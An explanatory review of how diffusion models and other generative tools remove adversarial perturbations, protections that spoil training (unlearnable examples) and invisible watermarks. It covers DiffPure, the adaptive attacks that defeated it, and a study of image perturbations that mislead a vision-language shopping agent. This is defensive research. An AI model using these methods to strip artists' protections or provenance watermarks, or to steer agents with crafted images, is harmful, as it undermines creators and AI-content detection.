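# How Ordinary Generative Models Remove Protective Perturbations and Watermarks

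## Hidden changes used as safeguards, and the models that undo them

A protective perturbation is a small, usually imperceptible change that someone adds to an image or recording before releasing it, to stop others from misusing it with an AI model. An artist might add one to a picture of a painting so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong style, and someone posting a selfie might add one to make the face harder to fake. Invisible watermarks are similar changes that carry a message, most often that an AI system made the picture. Research on such safeguards has grown quickly. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, counted more than 30 papers on perturbation-based protection for images in leading venues since 2024, and pointed to similar work on video, audio and text.

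Programs that use generative models to clean up grainy photographs, enlarge small ones or edit a picture on request often remove these hidden changes. Such tools are benign in the sense that their developers built them for another purpose, whatever a particular user does with them. Most of them rely on diffusion models, which learn to turn noisy data into clean data step by step. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists image and video generation, protein synthesis and weather forecasting among the applications of these models.

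### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

The methods behind these safeguards come from research on attacks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label, that is, the smallest $r$ such that $f(x+r)=l$ for a picture $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$. They found such a change for every picture they tried, usually one too faint to see, and named the altered pictures adversarial examples. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

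Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than optimised changes do. When the same researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly, while much smaller optimised changes reduced accuracy to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the usual explanation, which is that networks combine their inputs in a largely linear way. Thousands of tiny changes chosen to shift the output in the same direction therefore add up to a large effect, whereas random changes mostly cancel out.

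A change computed against one network can also fool another, which matters because people protecting a picture rarely know which model will process it. But in the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, the share of altered digits that a second network misclassified ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation in two main ways. A digital picture stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8/255 means that no value moves by more than 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The Euclidean or $\ell_2$ norm measures the total change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a standard benchmark for attacks on image classifiers, sets limits of 8/255 for the $\ell_\infty$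 norm and 0.5 for the $\ell_2$ norm on CIFAR-10, a collection of small test pictures.

Those two limits are quite different in strength. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Changing every value by the full 8 steps gives a Euclidean norm of $8/255 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the separate Euclidean limit. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) reports this ceiling as 443/255. For a 512 × 512 picture, the same per-value limit allows a norm of almost 28, so a Euclidean figure means little without the picture's size.

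Whether a change of 8/255 counts as small depends on whether people or programs are trying to detect it. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, follow earlier work in treating it as imperceptible to people. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls it unrealistically strong, because even simple detection programs caught almost all the pictures that a standard attack had altered within that limit. They can both be right, because a pattern that no human notices may still be statistically unusual, and a model trained on ordinary pictures is well placed to detect it.

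### Four uses of the same trick

Misleading a classifier is the original use, and normally an attack: someone alters a picture so that a system mislabels it.

The other uses of the technique are safeguards, one of which is to spoil training. Huang and colleagues make "unlearnable examples" by adding noise that reduces the training error on a picture to almost zero, so that a network learns almost nothing from it. A standard network classified 94.77% of clean test pictures correctly when trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 19.93% when trained on the altered versions.

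Hidden changes are also used to block imitation or editing. *Glaze* (2023) describes a tool for artists that shifts the features a model associates with style while barely changing how the picture looks, so that a generator trained on the work imitates some other style. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) introduced PhotoGuard, which "immunizes" a photograph so that a diffusion model's edits of it look unrealistic. It searches for a small change that drives the editor's output towards an unrelated target picture. A serious limitation is that this search needs a model to compute against. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that perturbations of this kind had no effect on commercial editing systems whose internals the defender could not inspect.

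The remaining use of hidden changes is to carry a watermark. A pixel-level watermark is a small numerical change to a finished picture, which a matching detector can read. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version, which by then had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. A semantic watermark alters the content or layout of a picture, usually while a model is generating it, so the change need not be numerically small.

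Whether removing a hidden change counts as a defence or an attack depends on what the change was for. If someone has altered a picture to fool a classifier, removing the alteration is a defence, and researchers have put much effort into building purifiers, generative models that remove a hidden change while keeping what people see or hear. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built one from an existing diffusion model and proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked pictures closer together. Using the same method on a protected painting or a watermarked image is an attack, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note this symmetry in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*.

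Someone removing a perturbation has a second-mover advantage, because they can choose their method after seeing the defender's. As Pleimling and colleagues stress, a defender has one chance to protect a picture. Once the picture is public, the perturbation is fixed, while anyone who wants to remove it can wait for newer models.

### How a diffusion model rebuilds a picture

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that later systems adapted. Training starts from a clean picture $x_0$. The procedure picks a noise level $t$ at random and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

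$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the noise level $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the picture goes from slightly grainy to almost entirely noise. The network takes the noisy picture and the noise level and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise across a large collection of pictures.

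To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise. At each step, it estimates the noise, removes a portion and adds back a little fresh randomness. The original version repeats this 1,000 times. Large shapes appear before fine details.

A user can also start the process from an existing picture instead of pure noise, by adding a moderate amount of noise to the picture and running only the remaining steps. A low noise level removes only the fine detail. As the level rises, more is lost, until only the large-scale features survive and the model generates the rest. Adding more noise therefore erases more of any hidden change, but also more of the original picture.

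Ho and colleagues also measured how much of a picture's information describes imperceptible detail. Used as a compression program, their model needed 3.75 bits per colour value to store a CIFAR-10 picture exactly, and 1.97 of those bits described imperceptible distortions. Leaving them out changed the values by a root-mean-square average of 0.95 steps on the 0–255 scale. The usual perturbation limit is 8 steps, so this measurement alone does not show that a diffusion model discards a typical perturbation. The added noise must also drown out the perturbation. The training method tends to favour removal too, because it gives less weight to nearly clean pictures, where the faintest detail matters.

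### What a latent space discards

Running all those steps on full-size pictures takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into a latent space, a compressed representation of the picture. An encoder shrinks the picture to a grid, the diffusion steps run on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512 × 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 × 64 grid.

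The encoder and decoder have to discard some information, and their design favours discarding details people will not notice. They learn together from two signals. One compares the original and rebuilt pictures in a way that tracks human perception, and the other penalises patches that look unrealistic. Neither rewards preserving a faint pattern that nobody sees. As Rombach and colleagues put it, "high-frequency, imperceptible details are abstracted away".

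A faint perturbation can survive the encoder if a defender optimises it against the encoder itself. *Glaze* does this with a feature extractor from a public model such as Stable Diffusion. It reports that fooling such a model is harder than fooling a face-recognition system, because a model that has to reconstruct the picture keeps more information about it, and shifting that information by the same amount takes a larger perturbation.

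### Denoisers, upscalers, restorers and editors

The tools differ mainly in what is wrong with the input. A denoiser receives a grainy picture, an upscaler one with too few pixels, and a restoration model a blurred or damaged photograph. A prompt-guided editor receives a picture and a written instruction. All of them return a complete picture, using what they have learned about ordinary pictures to fill in whatever is missing or doubtful. Rombach and colleagues used one model family for upscaling, filling in missing regions and generating pictures from text, varying the extra input that steers it.

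Zhao and colleagues put the resemblance into a single formula for regeneration, their method of removing a watermark by adding noise and rebuilding the image:

$$\hat{x} = \mathcal{A}\big(\phi(x_w) + \text{noise}\big)$$

$x_w$ is the watermarked picture, and $\phi$ either leaves it unchanged or encodes it into a latent space. $\mathcal{A}$ can be any method that reconstructs a picture, from a classical noise filter to a diffusion model. Some autoencoders, which compress a picture and reconstruct it, inject noise while encoding, so they need no extra noise.

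General image editors fit the pattern less obviously because they aren't marketed as noise filters. Pleimling and colleagues argue that they still work as denoisers, because they were trained on enormous collections of mostly clean pictures and most of them operate in a latent space. The argument is weaker for OpenAI's GPT-4o image model, which generates a picture piece by piece instead of by diffusion and whose architecture is not public. Its resemblance to a denoiser is based on what it does to pictures rather than on a known mechanism.

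There is little reason to expect a model to reproduce a detail that people cannot perceive and that ordinary data do not contain. Training gives little weight to imperceptible details, and once noise or compression has blurred an unlikely pattern, a model that fills gaps with likely content has no source from which to restore it. Zhao and colleagues formalized this intuition as a theorem for watermarks that stay within a small Euclidean distance of the original. Removal can still fail if a perturbation is too strong for the noise level a user can tolerate, or if a mark is in the visible content, which a purifier must keep for its output to be useful. How often either happens has to be measured by experiment.

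### Scoring the outcome

The main measure for watermarks is the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, meaning the share of marked pictures that a detector finds when it wrongly flags a set share of unmarked ones. *WAVES* (2024), a benchmark of watermark removal, sets the false-positive rate at 0.1% because wrongly flagging an unmarked picture can be harmful. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of measure to test 32 watermarks against 34 removal methods.

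The detection threshold depends on how many bits an unmarked picture would match by chance. For a 32-bit watermark, that is about 16 if each extracted bit behaves like a fair coin. Zhao and colleagues require 23 matches, which about one in a hundred unmarked pictures would reach by chance. Holding false alarms to 0.1% would require 26. A remover therefore doesn't have to erase the whole message, because ten wrong bits are enough to defeat the 23-bit threshold and seven are enough to defeat the 26-bit one.

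For classifiers, the measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a system still classifies correctly under attack. Strictly, an input should count only if no perturbation within the limit changes the answer. Researchers can't check every perturbation, so they run strong attacks and report the share still classified correctly, which a better attack could still lower. Better attacks are often adaptive, meaning they are designed with knowledge of the defence. Croce and colleagues excluded defences with random components from their ranking because standard attacks tend to overestimate their robustness. Diffusion purifiers add random noise by design, so claims about their robustness need the same caution.

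*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model in the ranking for CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit has an accuracy of 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean pictures. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean pictures.

The remaining scores measure how much of the picture survived. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, converts the average squared difference between two pictures into decibels, and higher means closer. If every colour value moves by 8 steps, PSNR is about 30. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions, and identical pictures score 1. LPIPS feeds both pictures through an image-recognition network and measures how far the network's internal activations differ, so lower means closer (*AEROBLADE*, 2024). Zhang, Isola and colleagues developed LPIPS in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features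 as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) with 484,000 human judgements, and found that it matched people's opinions much better than the older scores did.

A rebuilt image can score well and still be a poor copy of the original. Zhang and colleagues note, for example, that blur changes what people see a great deal but barely changes the Euclidean distance, on which PSNR depends. LPIPS handles blur better, but it is based on human judgements of 64 × 64 pixel patches, chosen to keep attention on low-level similarity. None of the three scores measures whether a rebuilt face still shows the same person, and Pleimling and colleagues warn that a higher noise level can alter a face's identity. Gowal and colleagues concluded that common automated quality scores are unreliable except as stand-ins during development, and relied heavily on human raters.

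## DiffPure, a diffusion model that cleans attacked images before classification

Purification started as a way to protect classifiers. The main alternative is adversarial training, which attacks a classifier during training and teaches it the right labels for the attacked pictures. This works fairly well against the kind of attack used in training and poorly against others. In a comparison by Nie and colleagues, a network trained on changes of up to 8/255 per colour value correctly classified 49.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures under that kind of attack, but only 4.8% when the attacker shifted pixels slightly instead of recolouring them.

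Purification cleans each image before classification and doesn't change the classifier, so it can be added to one already in use. The purifier learns from ordinary images rather than attacked ones, so its owner doesn't have to predict how an attacker will proceed.

Cleaning images with a generative model is an older idea than diffusion models. In 2018 Samangouei and colleagues based Defense-GAN on a generative adversarial network, which learns to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The same year Song and colleagues used a model that generates a picture piece by piece, basing each piece on the earlier ones. Others used energy-based models, which score how plausible a picture is and change it in small random steps to improve the score. Most of these defences did badly once attackers took the purifier into account. On CIFAR-10, Song's purifier had a robust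 accuracy of 9% under an adaptive attack, while a 2021 method from Yoon and colleagues, already close to a diffusion model, had 70%. Nie and colleagues attributed the weak results to a lack of randomness and to the generators of the time, some of which reproduced only part of the variety in their training data or made poor pictures.

### The two steps and the two theorems

DiffPure, the purifier of Nie and colleagues, first adds noise to the incoming picture $x_a$, just as in the training of a diffusion model:

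$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}$$

The noise level $t^*$ is now a fraction between 0 and 1, so a level of 0.1 corresponds to 100 of the usual 1,000 steps. The function $\beta$ sets how fast noise is added and rises steadily with time.

The second step runs the model backwards from $t^*$ to 0. Nie and colleagues describe this as a stochastic differential equation, which a computer solves in small steps of length $h$:

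$$x \leftarrow x + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,h\,\big[x + 2\,s_\theta(x,t)\big] + \sqrt{\beta(t)\,h}\;z$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction in which noisy pictures become more probable, and $z$ is fresh random noise. DiffPure therefore uses randomness both when it first adds noise to the picture and at every step of rebuilding it. The classifier then receives the rebuilt picture.

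Nie and colleagues justified the first step with a theorem about two collections of pictures, one clean with distribution $p$ and one attacked with distribution $q$. As noise is added to both, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_t\|q_t)}{\partial t} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,g^2(t)\,D_F(p_t\|q_t) \le 0$$

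The factor $g^2(t)$ equals $\beta(t)$ here and is positive. The Fisher divergence $D_F$ is an average of squared differences, so it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The KL divergence therefore decreases as long as the distributions differ.

The theorem covers only the noising step, not the rebuilding, and it doesn't give the rate at which clean and attacked images grow more alike. It also holds for any two collections of pictures. Noise makes photographs of cats more like photographs of dogs too, which is why the noise level can't be very high. *NADD* (2026) also points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a rebuilt picture will belong to the same class as the original.

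A second theorem addresses that limit. It assumes that the network's output stays below a fixed size, and it limits how far the purified picture can lie from the clean original, with any chosen probability short of certainty. With $\alpha$ short for $\alpha(t^*)$ and $r$ for the perturbation, the limit is

$$\text{distance} \le \|r\| + C\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} + \frac{S}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

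Here $C$ depends on the number of colour values and the chosen probability, and $S$ depends on the assumed maximum of the network's output. The last two terms grow with the noise level, so the result can differ more from the original when more noise is added.

But the bound is smallest when $t^*$ is zero, where it equals the size of the perturbation and DiffPure does nothing. For a CIFAR-10 picture at noise level 0.1, the middle term alone is about 27 if the bound is to hold with 95% probability, while the largest perturbation within the 8/255 limit measures about 3.5 on the same scale. The bound gives a reason to keep the noise low, but it doesn't show that purification brings a picture closer to the original.

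Nie and colleagues chose the noise level by experiment. As the noise rose, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy on attacked images first rose and then fell. The best level was low, though it varied with the type of attack.

### What noise alone does to a perturbation

It is tempting to think that the noise simply buries the perturbation. A worked example shows that it does not.

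*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives the usual noise schedule, in which the variance added per step grows linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. At a noise level of 0.1, a CIFAR-10 picture goes through the first 100 steps, after which $\alpha$ is about 0.90. The picture keeps 95% of its contrast, and each colour value, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, receives random noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$, or about 0.32. A perturbation of 8/255 comes to about 0.06 on this scale, so the standard deviation of the noise is more than five times as large.

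The perturbation is a pattern across 3,072 values, however, and the noise in each value is independent of the rest. Someone who had the clean picture and knew the pattern could subtract the picture, multiply what remained by the pattern's signs, and add everything up. The contributions of the pattern accumulate in proportion to 3,072, those of the noise only in proportion to its square root:

$$\frac{0.06 \times 3072}{0.32 \times \sqrt{3072}} \approx 10$$

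The pattern would stand out by about 10 standard deviations, enough to detect it without doubt. Real attacks don't always move every value by the full amount, so a typical one would stand out by nearer 6. Reducing the figure from 10 to 1 would take a noise level of around 0.5, at which the picture has lost nearly three quarters of its contrast and the noise over it is three times as strong as before.

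So the perturbation is still there after the noising step, and DiffPure works only if the rebuilding step fails to restore it. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, quote a formula from earlier work for how an ideal diffusion model would choose its output $\hat{x}$ given an incoming picture $x$:

$$\Pr(\hat{x}\,|\,x) \;\propto\; p(\hat{x})\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\|\hat{x}-x\|^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

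The first factor is larger for more plausible pictures, and the second is larger for pictures closer to the input. In the example, the second factor is about $e^{52}$ times larger for a copy that keeps the perturbation than for the clean original. Spread over 3,072 values, that is a difference of less than 2% per value. An ideal model will remove the perturbation if the first factor favours the clean original by a slightly larger margin. A real network only approximates the ideal, and an attacker who knows about the purifier can search for perturbations on which the approximation is poor.

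### How the first results held up

Nie and colleagues attacked 512 CIFAR-10 pictures with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, within the 8/255 limit. DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra training data. On clean pictures, DiffPure's accuracy was 89.02%. Against the pixel-shifting attack that reduced an adversarially trained network to 4.8%, DiffPure had an accuracy of 55.0%. It was slow, and Nie and colleagues warned that it couldn't handle changes to a picture's colours, to which diffusion models are sensitive.

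An adaptive attack on such a system needs a gradient, which measures how the classifier's output would change with each colour value of the input. A computer normally calculates this by working backwards through every operation, but storing all the steps of a diffusion model takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to recover the intermediate states instead of storing them. The method is exact in theory, but Lee and Kim pointed out that in practice its accuracy is limited by that of the numerical solver.

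Lee and Kim calculated gradients through a shortened diffusion process, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and so fits in memory. They also averaged over 20 random runs at each step of the attack, since DiffPure's output varies slightly between runs. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% when their attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used gradients from the shortened process. The defence was the same in both tests, so the difference measures how much the faulty adjoint gradients had inflated its measured robustness.

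The size of the correction varied widely. Under a Euclidean limit of 0.5, DiffPure's accuracy against the same improved attack was still 79.45%, about what Nie and colleagues had reported. Under the per-value limit, the accuracy of another diffusion purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

Kassis and colleagues then found errors in the gradient code that later researchers had used, including a rounding mismatch that meant the backward calculation evaluated the network at slightly different timesteps from the forward one. They also objected that most tests purified each attacked picture only once before recording whether the classifier got it right, although another run of the same purifier might have given the opposite result. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had raised the same problem in *DiffHammer*, noting that an attacker who can keep resubmitting a picture, as spammers usually can,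 needs only one run to succeed.

Kassis and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 17.19% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, counting an attack as successful if any of ten purifications led to a wrong label. They also proposed a fairer defence that purifies several copies of an image and takes a majority vote, which raised robust accuracy to 39.45%.

Kassis and colleagues then defeated the majority vote by adapting a watermark-removal method that spreads smooth, low-frequency changes over neighbouring pixels. Ordinary attacks change each pixel sharply relative to its neighbours, and random noise easily disrupts such fine patterns. Under majority voting, the new attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 0.00% with all three classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and to about 3% on CIFAR-10.

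These zeros aren't directly comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.84%, because the low-frequency attack doesn't limit the change to any one colour value. It instead limits the score on LPIPS, the perceptual measure, to 0.05, which earlier work had found small enough to escape notice. A real attacker has no reason to keep to a per-value limit if people can't see the difference, so the zeros are probably the better guide to security against someone who fully knows the defence.

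Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the failures. The purifier is itself a neural network whose behaviour at every step depends on the picture it receives, though defenders had treated it as a fixed filter. An attack with correct gradients therefore steers the diffusion model into producing pictures that the classifier will get wrong, in addition to exploiting weak spots in the classifier itself. Using an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier doesn't solve this, as the low-frequency attack still left a robust accuracy of 0.78%. Another kind of purifier repeatedly adjusts the picture towards what a diffusion model finds plausible. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, describe such methods as more resilient to adaptive attacks, but warn that faulty gradients can severely inflate the results here too.

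### Cleaning or randomness

One of Nie and colleagues' own experiments fits poorly with their explanation of why DiffPure works, which is that noise washes out the perturbation and the model then restores the picture. They replaced the random rebuilding process with an equivalent one without randomness, keeping the same model and noise level. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%.

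Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, argued that the protection comes mainly from randomness. They tested two versions of DiffPure, one with noise in both steps and one with noise only in the first, by giving the attacker the random numbers the purifier would use. If the first step provided most of the protection, revealing its random numbers should have hurt both versions equally. But the version with a deterministic second step lost nearly all its robustness, while the other kept a good part of it until the attacker also knew the second step's random numbers. They concluded that diffusion purifiers mostly hide the best direction of attack, and that their ability to clean "can be weak".

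The cleaning explanation still has some support. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) finds that part of the protection is genuine, since it survives when the random numbers are fixed and known, while the rest comes from the attacker's uncertainty. However, the paper's measurements on CIFAR-10 show that purification moves attacked pictures further from the originals. The average Euclidean distance rose from 1.077 to 3.641, with colour values between 0 and 1, and structural similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. These results rule out the simplest explanation, that purification works by bringing attacked pictures closer to the originals.

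When Liu and Wei held the random numbers fixed, the purifier shrank a cluster of slightly different versions of one picture from a radius of about 1.0 to 0.24. It also moved the whole cluster a long way in a random direction, but this does little harm because classifiers cope with random changes much better than with optimised ones. The shrinking reduces whatever difference the attacker introduced, and Liu and Wei found that the amount of shrinking predicts how much genuine robustness a purifier adds. The added robustness is modest. They cite a robust accuracy of 16.8%, which Liu and colleagues measured when the attacker knew all the random numbers.

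Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They added small random changes to a picture and mapped how each point of the purified output responded. Few points stayed unchanged, as most would have if the purifiers restored the original. Many shifted in one consistent direction whatever the change had been, so the purifier had smoothed or redirected the perturbation without undoing it. The points that still responded erratically, which an attacker can exploit, overlapped across purifiers, including blurring, JPEG compression and diffusion models.

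Because of that overlap, keeping the choice of purifier secret gives little protection. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations against a small, fast diffusion purifier and tested them on purifiers that were not used in the attack. With perturbations limited to 4/255, 63.6% fooled the classifier behind DiffPure, compared with 6.0% for a plain attack that took no account of any purifier.

Both accounts can be right, but the evidence suggests that randomness contributes more than cleaning does. Fresh random numbers hinder an attacker who gets one try much more than one who can average over many runs or resubmit. The 6.0% figure is more relevant to most of the safeguards in the later cases, because whoever protects a picture has to settle on a perturbation before anyone chooses a purifier.

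### Purifying what an AI agent sees

Nearly all of this work used small images and simple classifiers. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers in front of a vision-language agent, an AI system that reads a screenshot or photograph and acts on it. The agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, and anyone who supplies content to a web page can download such a model and compute a perturbation against it.

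In the main test, the agent had to pick a requested product from a web shop page showing five products. The attacker altered the photograph of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. Each colour value could change by up to 64/255, which is visible to people, though human annotators still recognised the products as well as before. Lin and colleagues also optimised the perturbations to survive JPEG compression, rescaling, blur and noise, since websites routinely recompress and resize uploaded images. With no defence, the attacks succeeded on 37 of 60 pages.

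The purifier was Divide-and-Conquer, a method derived from DiffPure that adds more noise to the parts of a picture where the model's attention is highest. Lin and colleagues cut each page into overlapping tiles to run it at full resolution, and used a fast version with four denoising steps. They compared it with simpler treatments that lowered accuracy on unattacked pages by no more than the purifier did, about 3 percentage points. Against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, robust accuracy was 85.0% with the purifier and at most 40.0% with JPEG compression, coarser colours or added noise. This test used only sixty pages, but a wider set of attacks on 273 further pages gave nearly the same result, 83.2% against at most 44.0%, and the gap was as large with a second model.

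The simple treatments do badly here because the perturbations were built to survive that kind of processing. Heavier JPEG compression reached 68.3%, but it lowered the score on clean pages by 7.5 points.

The refinements in newer purifiers didn't measurably improve robustness, which depended on the overall noise level, as in the original DiffPure. Divide-and-Conquer was about as robust without its attention mask. Another purifier, SSNI, estimates how much noise each input needs. It scored 56.7%, against 75.0% for a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean images by the same amount. SSNI failed to distinguish the smooth perturbations from ordinary picture content, so it added too little noise.

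Text is harder to purify than product photographs. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, shrinking each picture to the 256 × 256 pixels that the diffusion model expects, as purifiers normally do, lowered accuracy by 35.7 points even without an attack. At full resolution, purification lowered accuracy by 4.0 points when the agent answered each question on 20 purified copies and took the most common answer, but by 10.8 points when Lin and colleagues averaged the scores of four copies. Purifying only the tiles with text lowered accuracy about as much as purifying the whole picture, while purifying only the other tiles barely lowered it. Attacks confined to the strokes of letters succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 5% for attacks on an equal area elsewhere, so a defender can't leave the text unpurified without leaving most of the attack in place.

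Finally, Lin and colleagues let the attacker know the defence and optimise through it on the page in question. The middle column below differs slightly from the 85.0% figure because it covers a wider set of attacks.

| Defence on web-shop pages | Accuracy lost on clean pages (points) | Robust accuracy, attacker unaware of defence | Robust accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
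| The same, with more noise outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Diffusion purifier with one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added random noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The diffusion purifiers kept a clear lead, and a little more noise improved protection considerably. Lin and colleagues describe these adaptive figures as upper bounds on the purifiers' robustness. That description is credible because their attack averaged its gradients over only two random runs per step, whereas Lee and Kim used 20 and Kassis and colleagues up to 128 on much smaller pictures. A stronger attack would probably lower the 57.5% and 80.8% figures further, as happened with DiffPure's own first results.

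## Unlearnable examples, images altered to spoil training

People who publish photographs can't control who trains a model on them. Unlearnable examples contain added noise that makes such training fail, so using a purifier to remove the noise before training counts as an attack.

### How a false shortcut spoils training

A network learns mainly from its mistakes, so a picture it already labels correctly teaches it little. Huang and colleagues used this by choosing noise that makes the correct label easy to reach:

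$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture with label $y$, $f_\theta$ is a stand-in network with weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\epsilon$ limits the noise $\delta$. Both levels minimise the loss, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack would maximise it over $\delta$. The procedure trains the stand-in network for a few steps, adjusts the noise to reduce the loss further, and repeats until the network makes almost no errors.

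The noise can differ for each image or be the same for a whole class. When each class has its own pattern, the network just learns to recognise the pattern. Even random noise spoils training when applied this way, although stopping training early avoids the effect.

A toy example shows how heavily a classifier can rely on a shortcut. Suppose ear shape is the only real difference between cats and dogs, and it averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible classifier is right 84% of the time. Suppose added noise then shifts a second, fainter feature to average +0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best classifier weights each feature by the gap between the class averages divided by the variance. Ears get a weight of 2 and the noise gets 0.4/0.0004, or 1,000, and the classifier labels almost every training picture correctly.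 In clean pictures the shift is missing, so the second feature varies around zero for both animals. If its standard deviation is still 0.02, the weight of 1,000 makes this random variation much larger than the ear signal, and accuracy falls to 54%.

Adversarial training was the first effective countermeasure. It adds new noise to the images during training to raise the loss, which makes the shortcut less reliable. To counter this, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced protective noise that minimises the loss even after adversarial noise is added.

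### AVATAR

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, applied DiffPure's approach to training data. Their purifier, AVATAR, adds noise to each protected picture once, rebuilds it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary training run. They tested it on seven protections, none designed to resist a diffusion model. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a standard network, ResNet-18, on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures after each treatment of its training data.

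| Protection | Untreated | Grayscale | JPEG | AVATAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 92.9 | 85.0 | 90.2 |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.9 | 92.1 | 84.7 | 91.0 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 20.5 | 75.8 | 83.7 | 88.5 |
| Targeted adversarial noise | 7.9 | 9.6 | 83.4 | 90.7 |
| NTGA, based on a theory of how networks train | 11.5 | 63.2 | 79.3 | 88.0 |
| DeepConfuse, noise from a trained generator | 15.8 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 89.4 |
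| Random coloured blocks, one pattern per class | 10.8 | 57.1 | 69.0 | 85.7 |
| Autoregressive noise, computed pixel by pixel | 12.1 | 35.9 | 85.0 | 91.6 |

AVATAR averages 89.3% over the seven protections, less than a percentage point below its result on unprotected pictures. So nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the purification itself rather than from leftover protective noise.

JPEG compression also removes most of the protection, but it damages the pictures more, reducing accuracy to 85.0% even on unprotected images. The diffusion model's main advantage over JPEG is therefore that it preserves the picture better. Grayscale conversion beats AVATAR on the original error-minimising noise, which depends heavily on colour, but does almost nothing against targeted adversarial noise.

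Dolatabadi and colleagues found that AVATAR matched or beat adversarial training in most cases. Adversarial training also has to be repeated for every new network, while purified pictures can be reused. The results of adversarial training depend heavily on the set-up. Against robust error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2023) list an accuracy of 49.2% in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, whereas Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured 86.01% in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*.

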